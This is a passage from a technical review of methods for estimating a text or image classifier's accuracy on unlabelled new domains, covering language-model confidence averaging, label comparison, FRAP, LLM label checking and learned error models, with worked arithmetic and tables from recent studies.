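Rammouz and colleagues used four base classifiers, whose average accuracy on Amazon reviews ranged from 57.4% for a linear model to 75.1% for GPT-4o-mini. Any single estimate for all four must be off by at least almost nine points for one of them. When GPT-4o-mini is also the base classifier, confidence averaging is nearly the same as averaging the base classifier's own confidence. The main difference is that the base classifier's prompt contains labelled examples.

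A better language model does not solve this problem. As its accuracy and confidence approach 100%, the estimated accuracy of every base classifier does too, even when the classifier is poor.

Confidence averaging can still rank domains, but only by how hard they are for the language model, as measured by its confidence. If the language model is more confident about reviews of novels than about reviews of power tools, the method ranks novels above power tools for every base classifier, including one trained on kitchen appliances that is more accurate on power tools. The ranking is useful only if the same domains are hard for both the language model and the base classifier, and Rammouz and colleagues found only weak correlations with true accuracy.

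A user with labelled source data could account for the base classifier by subtracting the drop in the language model's confidence from the classifier's source accuracy, as in difference of confidences (DoC). If that confidence falls from 95% on the source to 93% on the target, classifiers with source accuracies of 90% and 75% get estimates of 88% and 73%. This assumes that both classifiers lose the same two points of accuracy.

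#### How well calibrated is the language model?

Average confidence can be a poor estimate even of the language model's own accuracy. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) compared ways of obtaining confidence from models with published weights on five English datasets, including a sentiment dataset with five labels and a customer-request dataset with 151. The table averages their results over nine models. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

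| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error, points | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, every answer counts as certain | 72.4% | 27.6 | 0.50 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 72.4% | 25.4 | 0.57 |
| Percentage that the model states after its label | 72.2% | 21.2 | 0.66 |
| Five-step verbal scale, after the label | 72.3% | 15.0 | 0.64 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about its own answer | 72.4% | 22.7 | 0.74 |
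| Total probability of the label's tokens | 72.3% | 22.3 | 0.76 |

As with PAPE, average confidence differs from accuracy by at most the calibration error, and by exactly that much if the model is overconfident in every group. The first row is the extreme case, since $100 - 72.4 = 27.6$. Averaging the stated percentages could therefore overestimate the language model's accuracy by up to 21 points on average, before considering the base classifier.

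The verbal scale, which runs from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", had the lowest calibration error in the table. Token probabilities separated correct answers from wrong ones better, but that is useful for flagging individual texts, not for estimating an average. Sampling ten answers helped little, probably because the models mostly gave the same answer each time.

Some combinations did much better. With one way of scoring token probabilities, Qwen 3.5 9B had a calibration error of only 5.3 points. But a user needs labelled data to find out which combination works, and Cook and Song tried only one prompt for each method and dataset. They suggest temperature scaling with a small labelled set. Labelled source data could be used for this, but the correction may not hold on the target domain, just as a correction to the base classifier's own confidence may not.

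Other recent studies show that "the model's confidence" needs a precise definition. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that which of the two is better can depend on how researchers measure calibration, even when the answers are the same.

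Long label names also make a model's confidence harder to measure. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), models answered in free text, and their wording departed from the official labels more often on datasets with longer labels. The probability of that wording was therefore a noisy measure of confidence in a label, so the paper restricted its calibration analysis to one of nine datasets. Stated percentages are too coarse, because models use only a few values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reduces this problem by averaging over the probabilities of the digits the model could have written. In one comparison, this lowered the share of examples that had to be rejected to reach 98% accuracy on the accepted answers from 39.7% to 28.1%.

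### Label comparison

Label comparison does use the base classifier's predictions. Suppose there are two classes, the base classifier has accuracy $a = 0.80$, the language model has accuracy $b = 0.85$, and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other is wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, because with two classes there is only one wrong label to choose. The share of texts on which they agree is

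$$g = ab + (1-a)(1-b) = 0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71.$$

Counting agreement as accuracy would give 71%, nine points too low. The language model's mistakes cause this gap: when it mislabels a text that the base classifier got right, the comparison counts an error against the base classifier. Solving the equation for $a$ gives the correction

$$a = \frac{g-(1-b)}{2b-1} = \frac{0.71-0.15}{0.70} = 0.80.$$

With $K$ classes, two wrong models can also disagree. If each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong labels, independently of the other, the equations become

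$$g = ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{K-1}, \qquad a = \frac{g-\frac{1-b}{K-1}}{b-\frac{1-b}{K-1}}.$$

For three classes, such as positive, neutral and negative reviews, agreement in the example is 69.5%, and the correction again gives 80%.

The correction requires $b$, the language model's accuracy on the target domain, which is as unknown as the base classifier's. Assuming 90% instead of 85% lowers the two-class estimate to 76%, while assuming 80% raises it to 85%. The overconfident 93% from the earlier example would give 74%. The denominator also magnifies chance variation in $g$. When the language model is only 60% accurate, a one-point error in measured agreement changes the estimate by five points.

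On a single target domain, a user can rank classifiers by their agreement with the language model without knowing $b$, provided that $b$ exceeds 50% and the errors are independent. A classifier with 60% accuracy would agree with the language model on 57% of texts, compared with 71% for the classifier with 80% accuracy. The ranking is correct, but the 20-point gap in accuracy becomes a 14-point gap in agreement.

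Ranking domains is less safe because the language model's accuracy changes too. Suppose that in a second domain the base classifier is 82% accurate, but the language model is only 75% accurate. Agreement there is

$$0.82 \times 0.75 + 0.18 \times 0.25 = 66\%,$$

so the second domain looks worse than the first, although the base classifier does better there.

The language model can also be less accurate than the classifier it assesses. On the offensive-language tweets in Rammouz and colleagues' experiments, a RoBERTa classifier trained for the task averaged 87.8% accuracy, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 78.2%, even with labelled examples in its prompt. If their errors were independent, the two models would agree on about 71% of tweets, so using uncorrected agreement as the estimate would understate RoBERTa's accuracy by 16 points. GPT-4o-mini may be less accurate partly because a short instruction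 does not convey every convention the annotators followed in deciding what counts as offensive.

### When both models make the same mistakes

The classifier and the language model are unlikely to make independent errors. A sarcastic complaint can fool both, and they often learn from similar web text. Some developers also train classifiers on labels from a language model, so comparing a classifier with that language model would miss any mistakes the classifier learned from those labels.

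Suppose again that the base classifier is wrong on 20% of texts and the language model on 15%, but now both are wrong on the same 10%. At least one of them is wrong on $20 + 15 - 10 = 25\%$ of texts, so both are right on 75%. Adding the 10% on which they share a wrong label gives 85% agreement. In general, if both are wrong on a share $s$ of texts, agreement with two classes is

$$g = a + b - 1 + 2s.$$

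Here the shared errors flatter the base classifier by five points. The correction for independent errors makes the estimate much worse:

$$\frac{0.85-0.15}{0.70} = 100\%.$$

Agreement equals accuracy when $s = (1-b)/2$, that is, when the base classifier shares half of the language model's mistakes. Agreement underestimates accuracy if the classifier shares fewer of them and overestimates it if the classifier shares more. A user who sees only the agreement cannot tell which case applies.

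Errors can overlap just because the same texts are hard for both models. Suppose the base classifier is 95% accurate on the easy half of the texts and 65% accurate on the hard half, while the language model is 98% and 72% accurate. The overall accuracies are still 80% and 85%. But even if errors are independent within each half, both models are wrong on about 5% of all texts instead of 3%. Agreement rises to 75%, and the corrected estimate of the base classifier's accuracy is 86% instead of 80%.

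*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) provides evidence that language models share many errors on subjective labelling tasks. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the majority labels of human annotators, and Llama had 0.44. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels for one collection of texts, but the two Llama scores may cover different texts, so the exact difference is uncertain. Human review of the suggested labels did not remove the problem. For one label, GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.28 to 0.82 when the reference labels came from people who had seen its suggestions.

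Adding more language models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) proposes combining the labels of eleven models. It treats a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8, which measures agreement corrected for chance, as strong support for using the combined labels in place of true labels. But alpha would also be high if all eleven models made the same mistakes, such as misreading the same sarcasm.

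In a case study of classifiers built from language models, *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) found that a majority vote improved on a small labelled sample alone by a factor of 1.3, and a method that combined the sample with unlabelled data improved on it by a factor of 2.3. Prediction-powered inference, a comparison method in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026), also combines model predictions with some true labels. Corrections that use true labels need a labelled sample for every application, so *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) instead models the errors using repeated judgments.

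### A test on images: FRAP

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* tests a more elaborate form of label comparison, called Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), on image classifiers. FRAP uses CLIP or SigLIP, two models trained on captioned images, in place of the language model. They can classify a photograph without training on the task by comparing it with the name of each class.

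FRAP first puts the two models' confidences on the same scale. CLIP's raw scores give almost the same probability to every class, so FRAP looks for a temperature that makes CLIP's probabilities on the target images as similar as possible to the base classifier's. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident on that image. If $p_k$ is the base classifier's probability for class $k$ and $r_k$ the averaged one, the image's score is

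$$s = \sum_k p_k r_k.$$

For example, suppose the base classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while CLIP gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The base classifier gets a weight of $0.9/(0.9+0.7) = 0.56$, the averaged probabilities are 0.64 and 0.36, and the score is 0.61. If CLIP's probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the score would be 0.75. As in ATC, a threshold chosen on labelled source data converts these scores into an estimated error rate.

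The experiments used ten source datasets and 18 test settings, with base classifiers of several architectures, at several stages of training. The table gives MAE in points for FRAP and nine other methods, followed by three further comparisons. FMoW consists of satellite images. The last column averages results over the new-subtype tests of Living-17 and three similar datasets.

| Method | All 18 settings | MNIST digits | FMoW | New subtypes |
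|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by confidence | 13.76 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 22.6 |
| Average confidence | 12.30 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 20.2 |
| DoC | 12.70 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 20.8 |
| Disagreement of two copies | 14.87 | 25.1 | 6.0 | 18.4 |
| ATC, maximum confidence | 8.45 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| ATC, negative entropy | 8.48 | 13.8 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| ProjNorm | 10.46 | 14.8 | 22.2 | 14.0 |
| COT | 7.65 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
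| COTT | 6.72 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.32 | 10.6 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 | 12.4 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| CLIP labels used directly | 10.32 | 25.0 | 40.9 | 2.8 |
| SigLIP labels used directly | 9.21 | 32.1 | 41.3 | 3.1 |
| FRAP with a random reference | 8.10 | 11.3 | 2.5 | 9.2 |

ProjNorm originally measured shift through changes in a model's parameters, and the experiments used a version that estimates accuracy. COT uses optimal transport to compare the classifier's predicted probabilities on the target data with the source labels, and COTT adds a threshold.

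FRAP with CLIP had the lowest average error in the table, but COTT was only 0.19 points behind and did better in 10 of the 18 settings. FRAP's advantage came largely from the four settings based on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. Without them, COTT's average error would have been 5.2 points and FRAP's 6.9.

#### How much the outside model contributes

The random reference replaces CLIP's probabilities with random numbers, which contain no information about the images. FRAP's average error with this reference was still only 8.10 points, slightly lower than ATC's. Without useful information from a second model, FRAP's score depends mainly on the base classifier's probabilities, so thresholding it works much like ATC. Using CLIP instead reduced the error by 1.57 points. Most of FRAP's performance therefore comes from the base classifier's confidence and the threshold set with source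 labels, rather than from CLIP.

The labels of CLIP and SigLIP, used directly, did worse on average than FRAP with random numbers because of two datasets. On FMoW, both models' labels gave errors of about 41 points, and on MNIST the errors were 25 and 32 points. Averaged over the other 16 settings, the error was 7.5 points for CLIP's labels and 5.8 for SigLIP's, compared with 8.3 for FRAP with random numbers. SigLIP's labels also did better on these settings than FRAP with SigLIP, which averaged 7.4.

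On new subtypes, direct labels beat every other method in the table by a wide margin. A base classifier often gives wrong labels with high confidence on subtypes absent from its training data, so a model trained on many more subtypes, such as dog breeds, can help a lot. Direct labels would have been useless on satellite images, but FRAP's error there was only 3.4 points, probably because CLIP's labels are also poor on the satellite images in the source data, so the threshold can compensate.

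Fitting the temperature to the target images is of doubtful value. With CLIP, it reduced FRAP's average error only from 6.61 points with a fixed temperature to 6.53. With SigLIP, a fixed temperature gave an average error of 5.65 points, lower than anything in the table, and fitting the temperature raised it to 7.32.

#### Why FRAP failed on digits

MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and its test sets were two other collections of handwriting and a set of photographed house numbers. On these test sets, FRAP with CLIP had an error of 12.42 points, compared with 1.97 for average confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* attributes FRAP's weaker results in general to limits in the outside model's knowledge. This explanation fits MNIST, where using CLIP's labels directly gave an error of 25 points. Fitting the temperature also raised CLIP's calibration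 error on MNIST from 0.027 to 0.073, perhaps because it made CLIP more confident in labels that were often wrong.

However, CLIP explains only a small part of the gap. FRAP had an error of 11.3 points with a random reference, so CLIP added only 1.1 points. ATC with maximum confidence uses no outside model and was off by 10.3 points, while averaging the same confidences was off by only 1.97. A threshold chosen on ordinary MNIST digits evidently transfers badly to the other digit images. But FRAP did worse without a threshold, with an error of 16.8 points.

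These experiments involve only images, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* leaves an extension to text for future work. A language model probably handles product reviews well, as CLIP does dogs, but it may handle a company's private list of support requests less well, as CLIP does satellite images.

### Label checking

Tsymbalov (2025), in *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation*, tested label checking at a Russian company that wanted to know whether a language model could replace the people who check its classifier's labels. The classifier assigns customers' chat messages to about 250 types of request. The prompt described the predicted type and could include example messages, so the test was not strictly zero-shot. Expert judgments on 18,000 predictions served as the ground truth.

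Llama 3.3 70B accepted 97.4% of the correct labels, but also 54% of the wrong ones. If $r$ and $u$ are these two acceptance rates, the share of labels it accepts for a classifier with accuracy $a$ is

$$\gamma = ra + u(1-a).$$

At these rates, a classifier with 80% accuracy would get an estimate of $0.974 \times 0.80 + 0.54 \times 0.20 = 89\%$, and one with 60% accuracy would get 80%. Unlike confidence averaging, label checking distinguishes the two classifiers, but it overestimates both accuracies and shrinks the gap between them from 20 points to nine.

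Qwen2.5 32B judged single labels less accurately than Llama (80.6% compared with 87.1%), but its estimate for the classifier with 80% accuracy was closer, at 77% compared with Llama's 89%. Qwen accepted 87.3% of correct labels and 36.9% of wrong ones, so the correct labels it rejected nearly cancel the wrong ones it accepted. This cancellation depends on the classifier's accuracy, and at 60% accuracy Qwen's estimate would be 67%.

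The same algebra as before gives a correction, $a = (\gamma - u)/(r - u)$. A user can measure $r$ and $u$ on labelled source data, but the correction holds only if both rates stay the same on the target. If Llama accepted 65% of wrong labels in a new domain instead of 54%, the correction based on the old rates would estimate 85% accuracy for the classifier whose true accuracy is 80%.

The published figures also make the judges hard to compare. Each judge's overall accuracy and its rates for correct and wrong labels determine what share of the checked labels were correct. That share should be the same for all three judges, since each is listed as covering the full benchmark, but it is about 80% for Llama, 72% for Qwen and 60% for the company's regular human annotators. The mismatch makes Tsymbalov's comparison of Llama with people, who caught 83% of wrong labels, less certain than it looks.

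Keeping only the language model's confident answers catches more errors but leaves many texts unchecked. In this version, the language model replied with a single token, 0 or 1, and Tsymbalov discarded replies whose probability was below a threshold. Llama then caught 86% of wrong labels but gave an answer for only 57% of texts. This can be useful if people check the rest, but it does not give an accuracy estimate for the whole domain, because the texts without an answer are probably harder than average. Letting the language model reason before answering did not help, because it pushed the probabilities towards 0 and 1 even when the reasoning was wrong.

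A language model that is given only one text and one label has no information about the base classifier's typical errors, such as labeling every long list of faults a complaint. Adding examples of the classifier's past correct and incorrect predictions to the prompt provides this information, so the language model can model the classifier's errors rather than only check whether a label fits the text.

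## Learned error models

An error model can be a prompted language model or an ordinary classifier trained on thousands of the base classifier's right and wrong predictions. Drift regression predicts mistakes from a few scores chosen in advance, whereas a larger error model can learn from any pattern in the text.

### Building an error model

The procedure in Rammouz and colleagues comes down to five steps:

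1. Train the base classifier on labelled source texts.
2. Run it on other labelled source texts, and record $e_i = 1$ for each wrong prediction and $e_i = 0$ for each correct one.
3. Fit a second model that gives each prediction a probability $g_i$ of being wrong.
4. Run the base classifier and then the error model on the target texts.
5. Combine the error model's outputs into an accuracy estimate.

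Step 3 minimises the binary cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[e_i\log g_i + (1-e_i)\log(1-g_i)\Big].$$

For a wrong prediction, $g_i = 0.8$ adds 0.22 to the sum and $g_i = 0.1$ adds 2.30. The loss is lowest when each probability matches the classifier's error rate on texts with the same inputs to the error model. In the review example, the classifier mislabels 40 of the 800 short source reviews and 60 of the 200 long ones. An error model whose only input is length therefore learns an error probability of 5% for short reviews and 30% for long ones.

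Step 2 uses texts from outside the training set because a classifier makes few mistakes on texts it was trained on. *Predicting generalization performance with correctness discriminators* (2023) ran parsers, which turn sentences into formal queries, on their own training data and took wrong outputs from each parser's list of candidates. A review classifier with two labels has only one wrong candidate per text, so training on those candidates would teach the error model which labels are wrong, but not which mistakes the classifier tends to make.

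Even held-out data may contain few mistakes. The dataset in Rammouz and colleagues has just over 14,000 tweets from 15 cities, or about 930 per city, and their RoBERTa classifier labels 87.8% correctly. If step 2 used every tweet from an average city, the error model would have only about 115 mistakes to learn from.

### Three kinds of error model

The simplest version that Rammouz and colleagues tried is a logistic regression on pairs of neighbouring words. It gives more weight to pairs that are frequent in a text but rare elsewhere, and leaves out very common words. They chose pairs over single words and triples because pairs gave the highest Spearman correlations. If these are correlations with true accuracy across the test domains, the choice relied on target labels that a user would not have, so this model's results are slightly optimistic.

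The second version is a fine-tuned RoBERTa that receives the text and the label the base classifier assigned to it. Rammouz and colleagues list only word features for the logistic regression. The label matters for a review such as "Terrible battery, but I love it", where "negative" is probably wrong and "positive" is probably right. Without the label, an error model can learn only that such reviews are difficult. RoBERTa's input is limited to 128 tokens here, roughly the first hundred words. If a long complaint ends with a recommendation, neither the base classifier nor the error model receives that ending.

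Finally, they prompted four language models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 32B. The prompt contains example texts, each with the base classifier's label and whether that label was an error, followed by a new text with its label. The model must answer with one word, "correct" or "error". This involves no training, so the loss above does not apply.

### Averaging or counting

Suppose the length-only error model gives each of 100 long target reviews a 30% chance of error. Averaging these probabilities gives an estimated accuracy of 70%. Counting a prediction as an error only if its error probability is above 0.5 gives an estimated accuracy of 100%, because none does. For the whole target domain, averaging gives 80% and counting again gives 100%.

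Counting also loses information about how domains rank by accuracy. If the error model gives every text a 10% chance of error in one domain and a 40% chance in another, averaging predicts accuracies of 90% and 60%, while counting predicts 100% for both because no text reaches the 0.5 cut-off. Like average thresholded confidence, counting gives the right accuracy only if it misses as many mistakes as it wrongly flags correct predictions. Average thresholded confidence sets its threshold to make these numbers equal on source data, but a fixed cut-off of 0.5 does not ensure this. Averaging is better in this respect, because the mean error probability from a logistic regression with an unpenalised intercept equals the overall error rate on the data it was fitted to.

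Rammouz and colleagues give a general formula that counts errors at a cut-off of 0.5, but they report averaging the probabilities for the RoBERTa and logistic regression models. The language models return only a word, so their estimates must be counts. Differences between the error models' results may therefore partly reflect how their outputs were combined. A user who has only counts can correct them with the error model's hit and false-alarm rates on source data, as in label checking, if those rates hold in the target domain.

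### The assumption behind the estimate

Let $z$ be the information that the error model uses, such as a review's length, its words or its predicted label. For the averaged estimate to be right in general, the link between this information and mistakes must carry over to the target domain:

$$P_T\big(f(x)\neq y \mid z\big) = P_S\big(f(x)\neq y \mid z\big).$$

Drift regression makes this assumption with a drift score as $z$. When $z$ sorts the texts into a few groups, an error model is also equivalent to reweighting, because both weight each group's source accuracy by the group's share of the target domain. With length as the only input, the error model, reweighting and drift regression all predict 80% accuracy. They still predict 80% when long lists of faults start to accompany good ratings and the true accuracy is 68%. An error model trained only on source data is therefore no better protected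 against concept shift than these baselines. It can do better by using more informative features or by fitting the source data better.

Reweighting and error models differ on texts unlike any in the source data. If the source contains only written reviews, for example, reweighting has no examples to represent transcripts of spoken complaints. An error model still gives each transcript a probability of error, based on whatever words it shares with the reviews, but its output doesn't indicate that this probability is a guess.

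A language model also brings outside knowledge of what the labels mean. It may recognise that a list of crashes ending in "two hundred hours in and I can't stop" is praise, and mark the label "negative" as an error. Suppose that it flags 80% of wrong labels and 10% of correct ones. At a true accuracy of 68%, 320 of 1,000 labels are wrong, so it flags

$$0.8 \times 320 + 0.1 \times 680 = 324$$

labels and estimates an accuracy of 67.6%. But if the same texts had come with bad ratings, as in the case where the true accuracy is 80%, it would have flagged the same 324 labels. Its estimate is good only if the people who assign the target labels read the texts as it does. The examples in the prompt may also work against it, because they come from the source domain, where calling a list of faults negative was usually correct.

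### Predicting a model's own mistakes

Rammouz and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B both as base classifiers and as error models, so a model may judge its own labels. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model has an advantage in judging its own answers, using MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They collected written answers from several language models and had another model grade them against the answer key. They then fine-tuned language models on about 10,000 graded answers each to predict whether an answer was correct, and tested them on about 3,500 others.

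The table shows results for two large models. In the "question only" columns, the judge sees only the question and predicts whether the model will answer it correctly.

| Answers by | Judge | Accuracy, question only | AUC, question only | Accuracy, with answer | AUC, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
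| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

With the answers available, Qwen judged the correctness of Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. Without the answers, the two models were almost equally accurate, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of whether their own answers are correct.

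But the question-only accuracies are weak evidence for that conclusion. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so a judge that always predicted success would have scored about as well as the judges in the table. AUC is more informative, and by that measure Qwen had a small advantage in judging itself (0.763 compared with 0.732), while Llama had none. The other models tested showed no consistent advantage, with or without training.

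A record of many models' answers helped more. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models. On MMLU it judged 82.9% of answers correctly on average, compared with 80.7% for error models each trained on a single model's answers. It had eight times as many training examples as each of these, but the same number as all eight combined. It also worked on models whose answers were absent from its training data. For Phi-3-mini, it reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for an error model trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers.

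When the prompt included the five past answers most similar to each new one as examples, Qwen3-32B's accuracy in judging Gemma3-27B rose from 80.7% to 83.3%, and its calibration error fell from 16.6 to 11.9 points. Qwen3-8B did not benefit. Averaging Qwen3-32B's probabilities could still misstate Gemma3-27B's accuracy by up to that 11.9 points, whereas the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of only 2.9 points for the same model.

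Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that ordinary test sets can hide the advantage of using a model's own internal states to predict whether it will answer correctly. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three language models to make this prediction. On full test sets, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage over another model's. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so predicting one model's success largely predicts the other's. On questions that only one of the two answered correctly, the model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics, but a user cannot identify these questions without the correct answers.

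Agreement between models can replace a trained error model. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), agreement with two other models predicted which of Mistral-7B's answers were correct with an AUC of 0.820, compared with 0.699 for the consistency of its own repeated answers. For Phi-3-mini, consistency did slightly better than agreement, at 0.809 compared with 0.801.

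### Error models outside their training domain

An error model used in a new domain has to work on texts unlike those it was trained on. Xiao and colleagues trained their eight-model version on MMLU and applied it to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its AUC was 0.896, nearly matching the 0.895 of an error model trained on TriviaQA. Its calibration error was higher, at 10.5 points compared with 2.3 for the TriviaQA-trained model. It could still separate likely mistakes from likely successes, but its average probability was no longer a safe estimate of accuracy.

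Recalibrating the error model with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its calibration error to 3.1 points. This is useful for flagging individual answers. It makes less sense for estimating overall accuracy, because 5% of the data is about 700 graded answers, and the share of those that are correct is already an estimate of accuracy that needs no error model. At an accuracy of 80%, that estimate would have a standard error of 1.5 points.

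The AUC can also fall. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two language models write programs and then judge, with "yes" or "no", whether each program was correct. Their error model, a logistic regression on the language model's internal state, predicted whether this verdict was right. The table compares its AUC with that of the language model's confidence in the verdict. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries.

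| Test data | Qwen3-Coder, error model | Qwen3-Coder, confidence | gpt-oss, error model | gpt-oss, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same programming language | 0.761 | 0.644 | 0.774 | 0.542 |
| Another programming language | 0.668 | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.480 | 0.552 | 0.478 | 0.598 |
| BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.516 | 0.669 | 0.476 | 0.544 |

After a change of programming language, the error model's AUC fell by about 0.1, but it still outperformed confidence. After a change of benchmark, it performed close to chance and did worse than confidence in all four comparisons. For Qwen3-Coder, Campos and colleagues reduced the loss between programming languages by restricting the error model to a small part of the internal state that controls the verdict. Its AUC then fell only from 0.758 to 0.728, but the restriction gave no significant advantage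 with gpt-oss.

Some error models transfer better. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) trained one on general web text to find wrong words in the output of a text generator. It reached an AUC of 0.98 on simple children's stories. Mathematical text and code were hardest for both the error model and the generator, but the paper describes the overall drop in performance as "not severe".

### Training on artificial shifts

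An error model trained on one source domain has no examples of how accuracy changes under a shift. An older approach creates such examples. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2021), Deng and Zheng took labelled images from outside the classifier's training set, replaced the backgrounds, and applied random changes such as rotation or altered brightness. Each combination of changes gave a new dataset with the original labels, so they could measure the classifier's accuracy on it. They then trained a regression on at least a thousand of these datasets to predict accuracy from a dataset's statistics.

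One version was a linear regression on the Fréchet distance from the training data. Another was a neural network that also took as input the means and a summary of the covariances of the classifier's internal representations. The table shows estimates, in percent, for five real datasets, two of digits and three of photographs.

| Method | SVHN (digits) | USPS (digits) | Pascal | Caltech | ImageNet |
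|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 25.5 | 64.1 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 88.8 |
| Share with confidence above 0.7 | 10.1 | 43.6 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 94.7 |
| Share with confidence above 0.8 | 8.0 | 37.2 | 84.3 | 90.8 | 86.5 |
| Line fitted to the distance | 26.3 | 50.1 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Neural network | 27.5 | 64.1 | 87.8 | 89.4 | 91.8 |

On digits, the neural network had a root mean square error of 1.5 points, compared with 18 or more for counting confident predictions. On photographs, the network's error was 3.0 points, and counting with a confidence cut-off of 0.8 did slightly better, at 2.3. Deng and Zheng point out that a user could not have known to choose 0.8. They report an error of 1.49 points for a cut-off of 0.7 on photographs, but their estimates imply 3.6.

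The line underestimated accuracy on Caltech by almost 14 points. Deng and Zheng explain that Caltech's plain backgrounds put it at a large distance from the training photographs but also make its objects easier to recognise. The neural network could learn from the artificial datasets that a large distance of this kind does little harm to accuracy.

The method assumes that the artificial changes resemble the real ones. For text, a developer could swap product names or add spelling mistakes, but it is harder to turn a kitchen review into a convincing game review without changing its label. Every artificial dataset keeps the labels of the original images, so the regression has no examples of concept shift to learn from.

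## Running the comparison and reading its results

To compare error models with the baselines, researchers need labeled target domains and must hide the labels from the estimators. In an October 2025 preprint, Rammouz and colleagues reported such a comparison on tweets and product reviews. They conclude that error models based on large language models rank domains better and more consistently than the drift and zero-shot baselines.

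### Fifteen cities and fifteen product categories

The tweets come from GeoOLID, a dataset that Lwowski, Rad and Rios describe in *Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022). They started with tweets about Covid-19 posted in 15 US cities between February and May 2020. From these they searched for tweets containing swear words, slurs or phrases that often come before an insult, and added a random sample. Three students labelled each tweet as offensive or not. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers then relabelled the disputed tweets themselves, which raised the kappa to 0.83. The finished dataset has 906 to 1,002 tweets per city. The proportion that are offensive is 23% in Miami and 45% in El Paso.

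Rammouz and colleagues used star ratings to draw 1,000 positive, 1,000 neutral and 1,000 negative reviews from each of 15 Amazon product categories, so the classes are balanced within each category.

They trained or prompted each base classifier and error model on one domain and applied them to the others. They then compared the ranking of those domains by estimated accuracy with the ranking by true accuracy. If $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of domain $k$, and there are $n$ domains and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

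$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The preprint's formula uses the accuracies themselves instead of their ranks, which makes it the Pearson correlation. Rammouz and colleagues call their figures Spearman correlations throughout, so the formula is probably a mistake. The difference can matter because a single outlying domain can inflate a Pearson correlation. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) makes this point about evaluations of text generators.

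### Do language models rank domains better?

The table gives the average correlation over the 15 training domains, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The first two rows are the baselines, and the other six are error models.

| Method | Cities | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Label-text score ("Semantic Drift") | 0.042 (-0.283 to 0.420) | 0.302 (-0.164 to 0.641) |
| Zero-shot prompting | 0.253 (0.205 to 0.289) | 0.157 (0.099 to 0.211) |
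| Linear model | 0.126 (-0.038 to 0.301) | 0.346 (0.086 to 0.588) |
| RoBERTa | 0.419 (0.270 to 0.576) | -0.057 (-0.350 to 0.141) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.527 (0.401 to 0.611) | -0.086 (-0.236 to 0.174) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.625 (0.535 to 0.690) | 0.392 (0.005 to 0.588) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.635 (0.562 to 0.707) | -0.015 (-0.242 to 0.145) |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.314 (0.142 to 0.441) | -0.139 (-0.347 to 0.124) |

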